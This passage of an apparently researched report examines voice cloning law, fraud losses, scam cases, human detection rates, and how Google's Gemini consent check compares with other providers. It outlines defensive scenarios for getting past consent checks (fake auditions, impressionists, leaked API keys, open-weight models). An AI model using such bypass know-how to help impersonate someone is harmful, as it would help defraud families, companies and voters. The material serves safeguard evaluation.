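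California and New York have focused on contracts. Since January 2025, both states have made agreements for digital replicas of performers unenforceable if the replica replaces work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the agreement doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had no lawyer or union to represent them. If the mattress company in the earlier example relied on a one-line consent to "a synthetic voice model", that description could be too vague.

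Older laws can also apply. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors alleged that an AI company bought recordings from them for limited purposes, such as research, and then sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead, including claims under the state's long-standing ban on using a person's voice for trade without written consent. A company with only a recording of spoken consent could have trouble under that law too.

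No general federal law covers voice likeness. The NO FAKES bill, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Google's YouTube supports it. Like the ELVIS Act, the bill targets products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, so it wouldn't ban general cloning tools.

The bill's rules on licences would matter more to Google's customers. An adult could license a replica for up to ten years at a time, through a signed written agreement that describes the uses in reasonably specific terms. The consent sentence for Google's older product sets no time limit and describes no uses, so a company would need a separate contract. The bill has not passed, and unless it does before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

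## Impersonation and fraud: what the safeguards reach

Laws on disclosure and voice likeness work best against companies that can be identified and located. Fraudsters hide their names and addresses, so much depends on whether Google's safeguards can stop them before the fraud or help trace them afterwards.

### How much money people lose to cloned voices

There is no reliable figure for losses from cloned voices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received reports of $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams in 2025. Nearly $1 billion of that went to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies. The scammers used texts, emails, social media and search results as well as phone calls, and the FTC doesn't separate the cases that involved AI.

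The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts complaints that mention AI, for the first time according to PPC Land. The 22,364 complaints reported losses of $893 million, out of $20.9 billion for all complaints. These figures cover more than voice cloning, because 71% of the AI losses came from investment scams, in which criminals use AI to write chat messages and make fake videos as well as to imitate voices.

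| Reported in 2025 | Loss | Connection with cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| All imposter scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | No breakdown |
| All complaints mentioning AI (FBI) | $893 million | Counts voices, text, images and video together |
| Business email compromise involving AI (FBI) | $30 million | Counts cloned voices and AI-written emails together |
| Government impersonation involving AI (FBI) | $7 million | No breakdown |
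| "Distress" scams (FBI) | Over $5 million | The FBI describes these as using voice cloning |

In business email compromise, someone poses as an executive or a supplier to make a company send money. In a distress scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble.

The distress figure is the closest to an official number for losses from cloned voices, and it is only about 0.6% of the AI losses. It could be far too low, because many victims never file a complaint, and the FBI notes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. It could also include cases without AI, because someone who heard a sobbing grandchild can rarely prove that software produced the voice. Scammers ran the same fraud with human callers long before cloning was easy, using tears and a bad line to disguise the voice.

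### Documented cases

The best-documented political case is from January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters received an automated call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in it. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) puts the number of recipients in the tens of thousands. A political consultant, Steven Kramer, had paid a magician $150 to make the audio. The magician used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

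The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone services, fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, not for faking the voice. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025.

The FCC also ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the main US law on automated calls. A robocall in a cloned voice therefore generally needs the recipient's prior consent, at least on a mobile phone. Under that law, it makes no difference whether the person whose voice was cloned consented.

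More recent cases have involved fewer, carefully chosen targets. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages to get into the personal accounts of other officials and their contacts. In June, someone posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

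In February 2025, callers using what appeared to be a clone of the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy businesspeople for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which the police later found and froze.

Families are also targets. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) reports that Deborah Del Mastro heard what sounded like her terrified daughter on the phone and spent five hours caught up in a false kidnapping. Without a recording, it is very hard to tell afterwards whether such a voice was a clone or an actor.

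### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues tested voice clones of 220 people, made with the same ElevenLabs service that produced the Biden call. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial, so their situation was similar to that of an unsuspecting person answering the phone.

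| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, and a real scam call gives the victim more to judge by.

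For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran a much larger test, an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. They judged just 64.1% of the real recordings to be real, compared with 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong's conclusion that people increasingly distrust genuine speech is plausible, but some of the real speech in the later test came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, and those recordings may have been harder to judge.

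Training doesn't help people recognize fake voices much. Players in the game improved from 67% to 71% with practice, then levelled off at about 20 rounds. In an older experiment with 529 English and Mandarin speakers, listeners were right 73% of the time, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved the results only slightly.

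These results don't show how well a mother would recognise a clone of her daughter's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another listening study, also used unfamiliar voices, and notes that people have detailed and robust memories of their partners' and friends' voices. A clone that fools a stranger might therefore not fool a relative. On the other hand, the listeners in these experiments weren't frightened or facing demands for money.

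Suppose 100 grandparents get an emergency call in a grandchild's voice, and ten of the calls are fake. At the rates Müller and Choong found for commercial clones and real speech, the grandparents would distrust six of the fakes but also 32 of the 90 genuine calls. Anyone who judged by the voice alone would risk hanging up on a grandchild who needed help. Calling the grandchild's usual number is a much better test.

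### Voice authentication at banks

Some banks identify callers by comparing their speech with a stored voiceprint. Cloning threatens this system because the software measures the same qualities that a cloning model is designed to copy.

Journalists have shown that a bank's voice check can fail. In February 2023, Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account by phone, and a BBC reporter did the same at Santander and Halifax in 2024. Cox also had to give his date of birth, which a thief would need to know.

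In 2023, researchers at the University of Waterloo altered cloned speech to remove the traces that detectors look for. They beat some authentication systems 99% of the time within six attempts. A single four-second attempt against Amazon's call centre product worked about 10% of the time. A bank that locks the account after one or two failures is therefore much safer than one that lets callers keep trying, although cloning has improved since then.

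It is unclear how many banks still accept a voice as proof of identity, or how much money thieves have stolen by getting past these voice checks. The FBI's list of crime types has no entry for this kind of theft.

If a thief tried to make the clone with Gemini, the consent check would be the only Google safeguard likely to act in time, because the public SynthID detectors can't check live calls. A bank could use its own software to screen calls for synthetic speech, but it might turn away customers who have lost their speech and use a clone of their voice. The bank would do better to treat a matching voice as weak evidence and confirm large transfers in its app.

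### Google's prohibited-use policy and enforcement

Once a developer has a cloned voice, the main limit on its use is Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which describes a video model, lists misinformation, misrepresentation and misleading activities among the things the policy forbids. More specifically, the version Google published in December 2024 bans scams and impersonating a living or dead person to deceive others without explicitly disclosing it. It lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work.

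The ban on impersonation depends on what the user intends and what the listener is told. Google would receive the same text whether a comedian used it in a labelled sketch or a fraudster left it as a voicemail.

Under its published rules for the Gemini API, Google scans automatically for misuse, and staff review projects that the software repeatedly flags. Google can then limit a project's usage, suspend it or close the account. As of 2025, it kept prompts and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. If that still applies and covers cloned speech, Google may be able to find the request that produced a fake voicemail if the victim reports it within a few weeks, but may not be able to after three months.

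Closing an account doesn't remove audio the user already downloaded, and a banned user can try to open another account. The developer guide doesn't explain how Google looks for misuse of cloned voices in particular.

Google has been more cautious with video. Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video, but Google DeepMind restricted that ability in May 2026 while it worked out how to offer the feature safely. Four months later, Google released voice cloning with a consent check.

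### A false emergency call to a relative

Suppose a scammer finds a student's videos online and wants to phone her grandmother in her voice. The first safeguard is the consent check, which happens before a clone is made. The scammer has plenty of reference audio but no recording of the student reading the consent sentence, so Google should refuse to create the clone.

The scammer could fake the consent recording with another cloning tool, but anyone who can do that already has a clone that may be good enough for a phone call. Tricking the student into making both recordings, perhaps through a fake audition for audiobook work, is more worrying. Both would be in her real voice and on the same microphone, and the check would correctly find that they match.

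A scammer with a cloned voice could use several of the API's ordinary features. Google lists tags that make a voice sob, whimper or gasp, which writers of games and audio dramas need. Streaming and telephone formats would help with a live call. A line such as "Grandma, I've had an accident, please don't tell Mum" contains little that a content filter would block.

A grandmother who got a scam call in a cloned voice couldn't check it for a SynthID watermark during the call. If the scammer left a voicemail, she could check that before sending money. A positive result would be a strong warning, but a negative one shouldn't reassure her.

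Her best defences are independent of Google. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reports that the FTC advises families to pause and verify the story, and that scammers often demand secrecy to prevent this. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* recommends asking someone else she trusts if she can't reach her granddaughter. In Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026), a marketing professor recommends that families agree on a safe word. Retiree Report's *The AI voice grandparent scam* says AARP, the American organisation for older people, suggests something absurd such as "rubber ducky", which is easy to remember under stress and doesn't appear on anyone's social media.

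### A false payment order from an executive

Executives' voices are easier to clone than students' because companies publish hours of recordings of executives speaking at conferences and on earnings calls. The consent check should still stop an outsider who has only those recordings.

But the company may already have a clone, for example one its chief executive agreed to for training videos. Anyone who can use the company's API key, whether a thief with a leaked key or somebody in the communications team, could then generate a payment order in that voice without a new consent recording.

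Google's records would be more useful here than in most cases, because the request came from the targeted company's own project. They would help identify the culprit, but probably only after the money was gone. A finance clerk who received the order as a voicemail could check it for SynthID before acting on it. But the clerk would need a reason to be suspicious, and a watermark might not seem strange in a company that uses the executive's clone every week.

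The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses to business email compromise in 2025. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI, but losses in those cases averaged about $224,000. Quick action matters after a payment is sent. Across several kinds of fraud that year, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and managed to freeze 58% of the money.

A company can avoid most of this fraud with a rule that nobody sends money on the basis of a voice alone. The clerk calls the executive back on a number already on file, and a second person approves the transfer. If the company has cloned its chief executive's voice, it should tell the finance department.

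### A political robocall

The consent check would block a campaign worker who has only recordings of a politician's speeches. But an impressionist might get around it by recording both the reference audio and the consent sentence in the politician's voice. The two clips would match because the same person recorded both. Google's guide doesn't mention a list of public figures whose voices the company refuses to copy. A carefully written voice design prompt might also produce a voice close to the politician's without any consent recording.

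SynthID is more useful against a robocall than against a private scam, because thousands of people receive the same recording and only one of them has to save it. The Biden call lasted 40 seconds, which may be long enough to detect a watermark in phone audio. The detector in the earlier illustrative example needed 30 seconds. A reporter who got a positive result could tell voters within minutes that Google's AI had made or edited the recording, and Google could start looking for the account responsible.

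All of this would happen after people had heard the call. The New Hampshire calls went out two days before the vote, which left time for news reports and an official denial. A call on the morning of an election would leave only a few hours. The politician's opponents might also present a negative result as proof that the recording was real.

Investigators can also trace callers through phone companies' records, as they did with the New Hampshire calls, without needing anything in the audio. The FCC's rules apply whichever model made the voice, although the agency may be unable to enforce them against a caller outside the United States.

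### A consenting speaker whose voice is later used to deceive

Suppose one of the newsletter's writers agrees to have their voice cloned to read their articles aloud, and the company later uses the voice to recommend a fraudulent investment to subscribers. The writer passes the consent check honestly, so Google has no reason to refuse the request.

The watermark doesn't help much either, because every genuine issue of the newsletter has one too. Subscribers who have listened to the cloned voice for a year have good reason to trust it. The FBI describes investment scams that use AI-generated voices of trusted figures. In this case, the company wouldn't have to fake the figure's connection with its audience.

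The writer would probably find out only when a listener complained, which might be months after the first subscriber lost money. They could then easily trace the fraud, because they know which company has the voice. They could sue under their contract or a voice-likeness law, and report the company to Google, which could close its account.

Google could shorten the delay by giving speakers a log of what the company generates in their voice. A company might object to showing a writer its unpublished scripts, but even a monthly count of the minutes of audio generated would help. If the newsletter runs to 40 minutes a month and the count is 300, the writer has reason to ask about the other 260.

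### Whether criminals will simply use other tools

Google's consent checks won't stop a determined criminal, because anyone can download a cloning model such as Qwen3-TTS and run it on their own computer without a consent check. Organised gangs can share one working setup among hundreds of callers, so the effort of installing it hardly matters to them.

Scammers who switched from commercial services to free voice-cloning models might not lose much quality. In Müller and Choong's test, listeners missed 38.7% of the fakes from commercial services and 34.1% of those from models that work like VALL-E, a group that includes many free ones. If those rates held for scam calls, scammers who made the switch would fool about five fewer people in every hundred.

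The consent check is more likely to deter people who aren't in gangs. The magician in New Hampshire used a cheap commercial website. A jealous ex-partner or an angry employee may well give up if the alternative is to install a speech model and find a computer powerful enough to run it. A commercial provider can also act on its records. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the Biden audio within a week of the calls, whereas a downloaded model has no account to suspend. But those records lead investigators to the wrong person when someone uses a stolen card or a leaked API key.

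The check seems well worth the few seconds it takes an honest user, because it stops casual impersonators and keeps Google from being the easiest place to clone a stranger's voice. It probably won't make much difference to the FBI's fraud totals.

The consent check also makes Google's watermark less useful for detecting fraud. The better the check works, the fewer fraudulent clones come from Gemini, and the more often a voice with the watermark belongs to someone who agreed to be cloned. A family that tests a suspicious voicemail will then usually find no Google watermark, whether the caller was a relative or a scammer.

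### Reported misuse of Gemini 3.8 voices

None of the cases described here is known to involve a voice cloned with Gemini 3.8, and most of them happened before its release. That is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the models had been available for only about ten weeks by early December 2026 and victims rarely learn which tool a scammer used. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so its first figures for the period after the release will probably appear in spring 2027, and even those may not show which software was used. Google could provide better evidence by publishing how many cloning requests it refuses and how many accounts it closes for impersonation.

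## How other voice cloning services handle consent

By late 2026, spoken consent checks like Google's had become common but far from universal. OpenAI, Speechify and Microsoft also require a recording of the speaker agreeing. Mistral accepts the customer's word that the speaker has agreed. ElevenLabs does one or the other, depending on which of its two cloning products the customer uses.

### Cloning on the customer's word

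Mistral has the simplest process. A developer sends a name for the voice and an audio sample, and gets an identifier back. Mistral's *Voices* lists optional fields for the speaker's languages, gender and approximate age, but none for consent. Mistral requires consent only through its usage policy. A developer can also skip creating a voice and send the sample with each speech request, so to check consent reliably, Mistral would have to check it every time somebody generated speech from a new sample.

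ElevenLabs offers Instant Voice Cloning, which makes a voice in seconds and works best with one to two minutes of audio. According to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, the user confirms that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice. Neither these users nor developers who use the API send a consent recording. However, according to ElevenLabs' *Create IVC voice*, a reference page for the API, if the samples match a protected voice, the new voice needs verification before anyone can use it.

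Google hasn't documented a list of protected voices for Gemini. Such a list could help against the impressionist in the earlier robocall example, because Google would have the politician's real voice to compare with the recordings. It wouldn't protect people who aren't on it, including most newsletter writers.

People who have already lost their speech can't pass Google's check, but they can still use a service that relies on the customer's word. Such a service is also easy to misuse. Limebear's *Voice cloning API*, a guide that ElevenLabs published for prospective customers, advises them to treat weak consent requirements as a red flag, a standard that ElevenLabs' own instant product doesn't meet very well.

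### Fixed consent sentences

Google Cloud's Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice is the service most closely related to Gemini's voice replication. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Voice cloning* described access as restricted and told customers to request it. The feature's current guide doesn't mention a restriction, so Google may have relaxed the rule. The customer supplies a consent recording and a reference recording, each up to ten seconds long and ideally made in the same place. In the consent recording, the speaker has to say Google Cloud's consent sentence, which is available in 25 languages.

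Eight of those are Indian languages other than English, although AI Studio reportedly blocks Gemini voice replication in India. Publishing sentences in these languages suggests that Google doesn't think Indian law rules out cloning altogether, and that the block has more to do with how openly it offers the Gemini feature. It doesn't prove that companies in India can get access.

The developer sends Google the text of the consent sentence along with the recording. Google could use the text to check what the speaker said, but the guide doesn't mention this check or a comparison of the speakers in the two recordings.

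Google's Chirp 3 returns a voice cloning key, which its guide describes as a text string representing the voice data. If Google kept the same design for Gemini, a Gemini key contains the voice data itself, not just a pointer to a copy on Google's servers. Gemini keys expire after seven days, but the Chirp 3 guide gives no expiry date and says several devices can use one key at once. A stolen Chirp 3 key could therefore remain useful for much longer.

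OpenAI uses the same English consent sentence as Google Cloud, with its own name in place of Google's. It offers the sentence in 16 languages and rejects any consent recording that departs from the script or whose speaker doesn't match the voice sample, which can be up to 60 seconds long. Only eligible customers can clone a voice from a recording, and they have to go through OpenAI's sales team. Any API customer can create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person.

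Requiring an exact match prevents a developer from reusing consent given to a different company. Suppose someone consents to Google using their voice, and a developer sends that recording to OpenAI. Only the company's name is wrong, which is one word of the 21, so the word error rate is 4.8%. A check that tolerated a few errors would accept the recording, even though the speaker never agreed to anything involving OpenAI.

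As before, requiring an exact match rejects some honest speakers. Even if the software got only 1% of words wrong, nearly one honest speaker in five would have to read the sentence again. This is less of a problem for OpenAI than for Google, because OpenAI works with selected customers and lets each organisation create at most 20 voices from recordings.

OpenAI stores the consent recording as a separate item with its own identifier. A customer who is unhappy with a clone can try a better sample without asking the speaker to repeat the consent sentence, but can't use the stored consent in a different project. Because the sentence is always the same, a thief might be able to steal the recording and upload it again, but would first need an account that OpenAI had approved for cloning.

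In Microsoft's statement, the speaker gives their own name and the company's, and says they are "aware" that the company will "create and use" a synthetic version of their voice. The Google Cloud and OpenAI sentences mention only creating one. Although Microsoft's is a consent statement, the speaker never says that they agree. For its professional voices, which it trains on a larger set of recordings, Microsoft also uses the statement to verify that the training recordings are of the same person.

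### New phrases and own-voice rules

Speechify's API issues its one-time phrase when a developer sends the speaker's full name, and the phrase works only in that developer's workspace. According to Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*, a refused attempt uses up the phrase, so the speaker needs a new one for every retry. This prevents someone from editing a rejected recording and sending it back. Speechify's guide gives no limit on the number of attempts.

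Speechify also refuses to clone voices in some places. It determines location from the IP address a request comes from, so it has the problem with server locations described earlier.

Speechify added the phrase recently. Developers used to send only the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* dates the end of that method to 23 September 2026, the same day Google released Gemini 3.8 TTS. Speechify normally gives developers 12 months to adapt to such a change, but it allowed less time here because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability. Voices that developers had already created with a name and an email address still work, so the stricter rule protects only people whose voices had not been cloned by then.

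ElevenLabs' second product, Professional Voice Cloning, has the strictest rule about whose voice a customer may copy. Customers may clone only their own voice, even if somebody else consents, according to ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning*. The customer uploads at least 30 minutes of audio, preferably two to three hours, then reads a prompt aloud. An older ElevenLabs post, *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, says the speaker has ten seconds to read the prompt and five attempts, after which staff can verify the voice by hand. Customers who fail every attempt can now also wait 24 hours and try again.

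Under this rule, the newsletter company couldn't clone its writers' voices itself. Each writer would create a clone in their own account and share it with the company through a private link. This would mostly solve the deletion problem described earlier, because the writer would hold the account. It would also be expensive, because the free and starter plans don't include professional clones. An app with 5,000 writers would need about 5,000 paid subscriptions.

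### The services compared

In the table, "not documented" means that the provider's guide to the feature does not cover that point. The Microsoft row covers only the consent procedure, and dashes mark the points it leaves out. Mistral's entries date from May 2026.

| Service | Who may use it | Length of sample | Form of consent | Words checked | Speaker matched | How long the voice is kept | How output is marked |
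|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 TTS | Developers, except in blocked places | About 30 seconds | Spoken statement | Not documented | Yes | One year from last use; voice keys last seven days | SynthID and C2PA |
| Google Cloud Chirp 3 | Approved customers, as of September 2025 | Up to 10 seconds | Fixed spoken sentence | Not documented | Not documented | Customer keeps the key; no expiry given | Not documented |
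| OpenAI custom voices | Eligible customers | Up to 60 seconds | Fixed spoken sentence | Yes, exactly | Yes | Not documented | Not documented for cloned voices |
| Speechify API | Developers, except in blocked places | 10–30 seconds | Spoken one-time phrase | Yes | Yes | Not documented | Not documented |
| Mistral API | API customers | Not documented | Acceptance of the usage policy | No recording required | No recording required | Not documented | Not documented |
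| ElevenLabs Instant | Account holders | 1–2 minutes | User's confirmation | No recording required | Only if the sample resembles a protected voice | In the account; no expiry given | SynthID, in phases |
| ElevenLabs Professional | Paying customers, for their own voice | 30 minutes to 3 hours | Spoken prompt | Apparently | Yes | In the account; no expiry given | SynthID, in phases |
| Microsoft | — | — | Spoken statement naming the speaker and the company | — | Yes, for professional voices | — | — |

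ElevenLabs' own pages conflict on watermarking. Limebear writes that every generation contains SynthID, but ElevenLabs' help page *Audio Detector* describes a phased rollout that began with free users' speech. The help page is more specific, so someone checking a suspected ElevenLabs clone shouldn't assume that it has a watermark.

### The Consumer Reports test of 2025

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice cloning companies. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* lists them as Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, the researchers tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings, read each company's privacy policy and questioned the companies.

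Four of the six services Consumer Reports tested let users clone a voice without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or a similar statement. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement, but Consumer Reports found that easy to get around, which may be why Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* gives the number of companies with easily bypassed safeguards as five. Consumer Reports didn't consider Resemble AI's safeguards foolproof either. Four of the companies asked for only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn in The Register.

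The test showed what each company required at the time. With one speaker and six companies, it couldn't measure how often a working speaker check makes mistakes. Google's check, if it works as described, would have refused the basic attempt. Descript's result is more relevant to Google because it shows that requiring a spoken statement doesn't by itself make a process secure.

At least four of the six companies have changed something relevant since then:

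- **Speechify** has moved its API from the customer's word to a verified recording. Its consumer apps are a different matter. In July 2026, Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleged that they still relied on users certifying their own right to clone a voice.
- **ElevenLabs** has begun adding SynthID to its audio. That helps after a clone exists, but its instant product still accepts the user's confirmation.
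- **PlayHT** has closed, after Meta bought its team, according to Dupple's *The 7 Best AI Voice Cloning Tools in 2026 (Compared)* (2026).
- **Resemble AI** no longer sells voice generation, also according to Dupple.

It's unclear whether Descript or Lovo has changed its consent process. Of the four companies that only asked users to tick a box, just one is known to have replaced that with the kind of check Consumer Reports recommended, and only in its API.

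### Open-weight models

All the services in the table can refuse a request because the model runs on the provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so anyone can run the model on their own machine. Such models have many legitimate uses. A hospital might want to restore a patient's voice without sending recordings to another company, and researchers need open models to develop detectors.

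The developer of an open model can require consent in the licence, as Mistral does in its usage policy, but can't check whether users comply. Withdrawing a model doesn't work well either. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled the online repository of one of its open speech models after finding that people had used the model in unintended ways, but copies were already circulating.

Developers have more control before they release a model, when they can choose to publish only part of it. In July 2025, the French research lab Kyutai released the weights of a TTS model but withheld the network that turns a new recording into a voice, and supplied ready-made voices instead. Users could generate speech but couldn't clone a person of their choice. This works only until someone else builds the missing network, and it also prevents the hospital from cloning voices.

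Developers can also build a watermark into the model's weights, so that users can't avoid it by skipping a separate watermarking step. P2Mark, one of the research watermarks mentioned earlier, works this way. Further training or later processing of the audio might still weaken the mark. The EU AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from the duty to mark synthetic audio, which gives developers a reason to keep working on such watermarks.

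Hugging Face's consent gate is useful to website owners who host an open model and want to behave responsibly, but they have to choose to install it.

### How Google's design compares

Google requires more evidence of consent than Mistral or ElevenLabs' instant product, because the developer has to supply a recording of the speaker agreeing, and the voice in it has to match the one being cloned. Google's guide is also the only one in the table that gives an expiry period for a cloned voice, though regular use can postpone the date indefinitely. Google puts two kinds of mark on cloned speech, while most of the other guides don't mention any.

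Google has looser limits than OpenAI on who can clone voices and how many they can have. OpenAI screens its customers and allows 20 cloned voices per organisation. Google lets almost any developer create up to 200 custom voices per project, except in places where cloning is blocked. It also lets a company hold a clone of somebody else's voice, which ElevenLabs forbids for professional clones.

Because access to Gemini's voice cloning is this open, the consent recording matters more. A fixed sentence is less risky at OpenAI, where a thief with stolen recordings would also need an approved account. Speechify's API is open to most developers, but it requires a new phrase for each attempt, so old recordings are useless. If Gemini uses a fixed sentence, as Chirp 3 does, it combines Speechify's easier access with OpenAI's more reusable consent recordings, which would be the weakest point in its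 design compared with these two services. Gemini doesn't have this weakness if it issues a new phrase for each attempt.

Google's guide doesn't show which of these is true. The other providers' guides leave out most of the same information, and none gives error rates for the provider's speaker check. A detailed guide also doesn't guarantee that the check works, as Speechify's earlier lapse showed.

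An independent test would be more informative than any of these guides. Testers could recruit volunteers and submit one volunteer's reference audio with another's consent recording. If a service refused all of about 300 such mismatched pairs, the testers could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of similar attempts. They would also have to submit pairs from the same person to check that the service doesn't refuse everyone.
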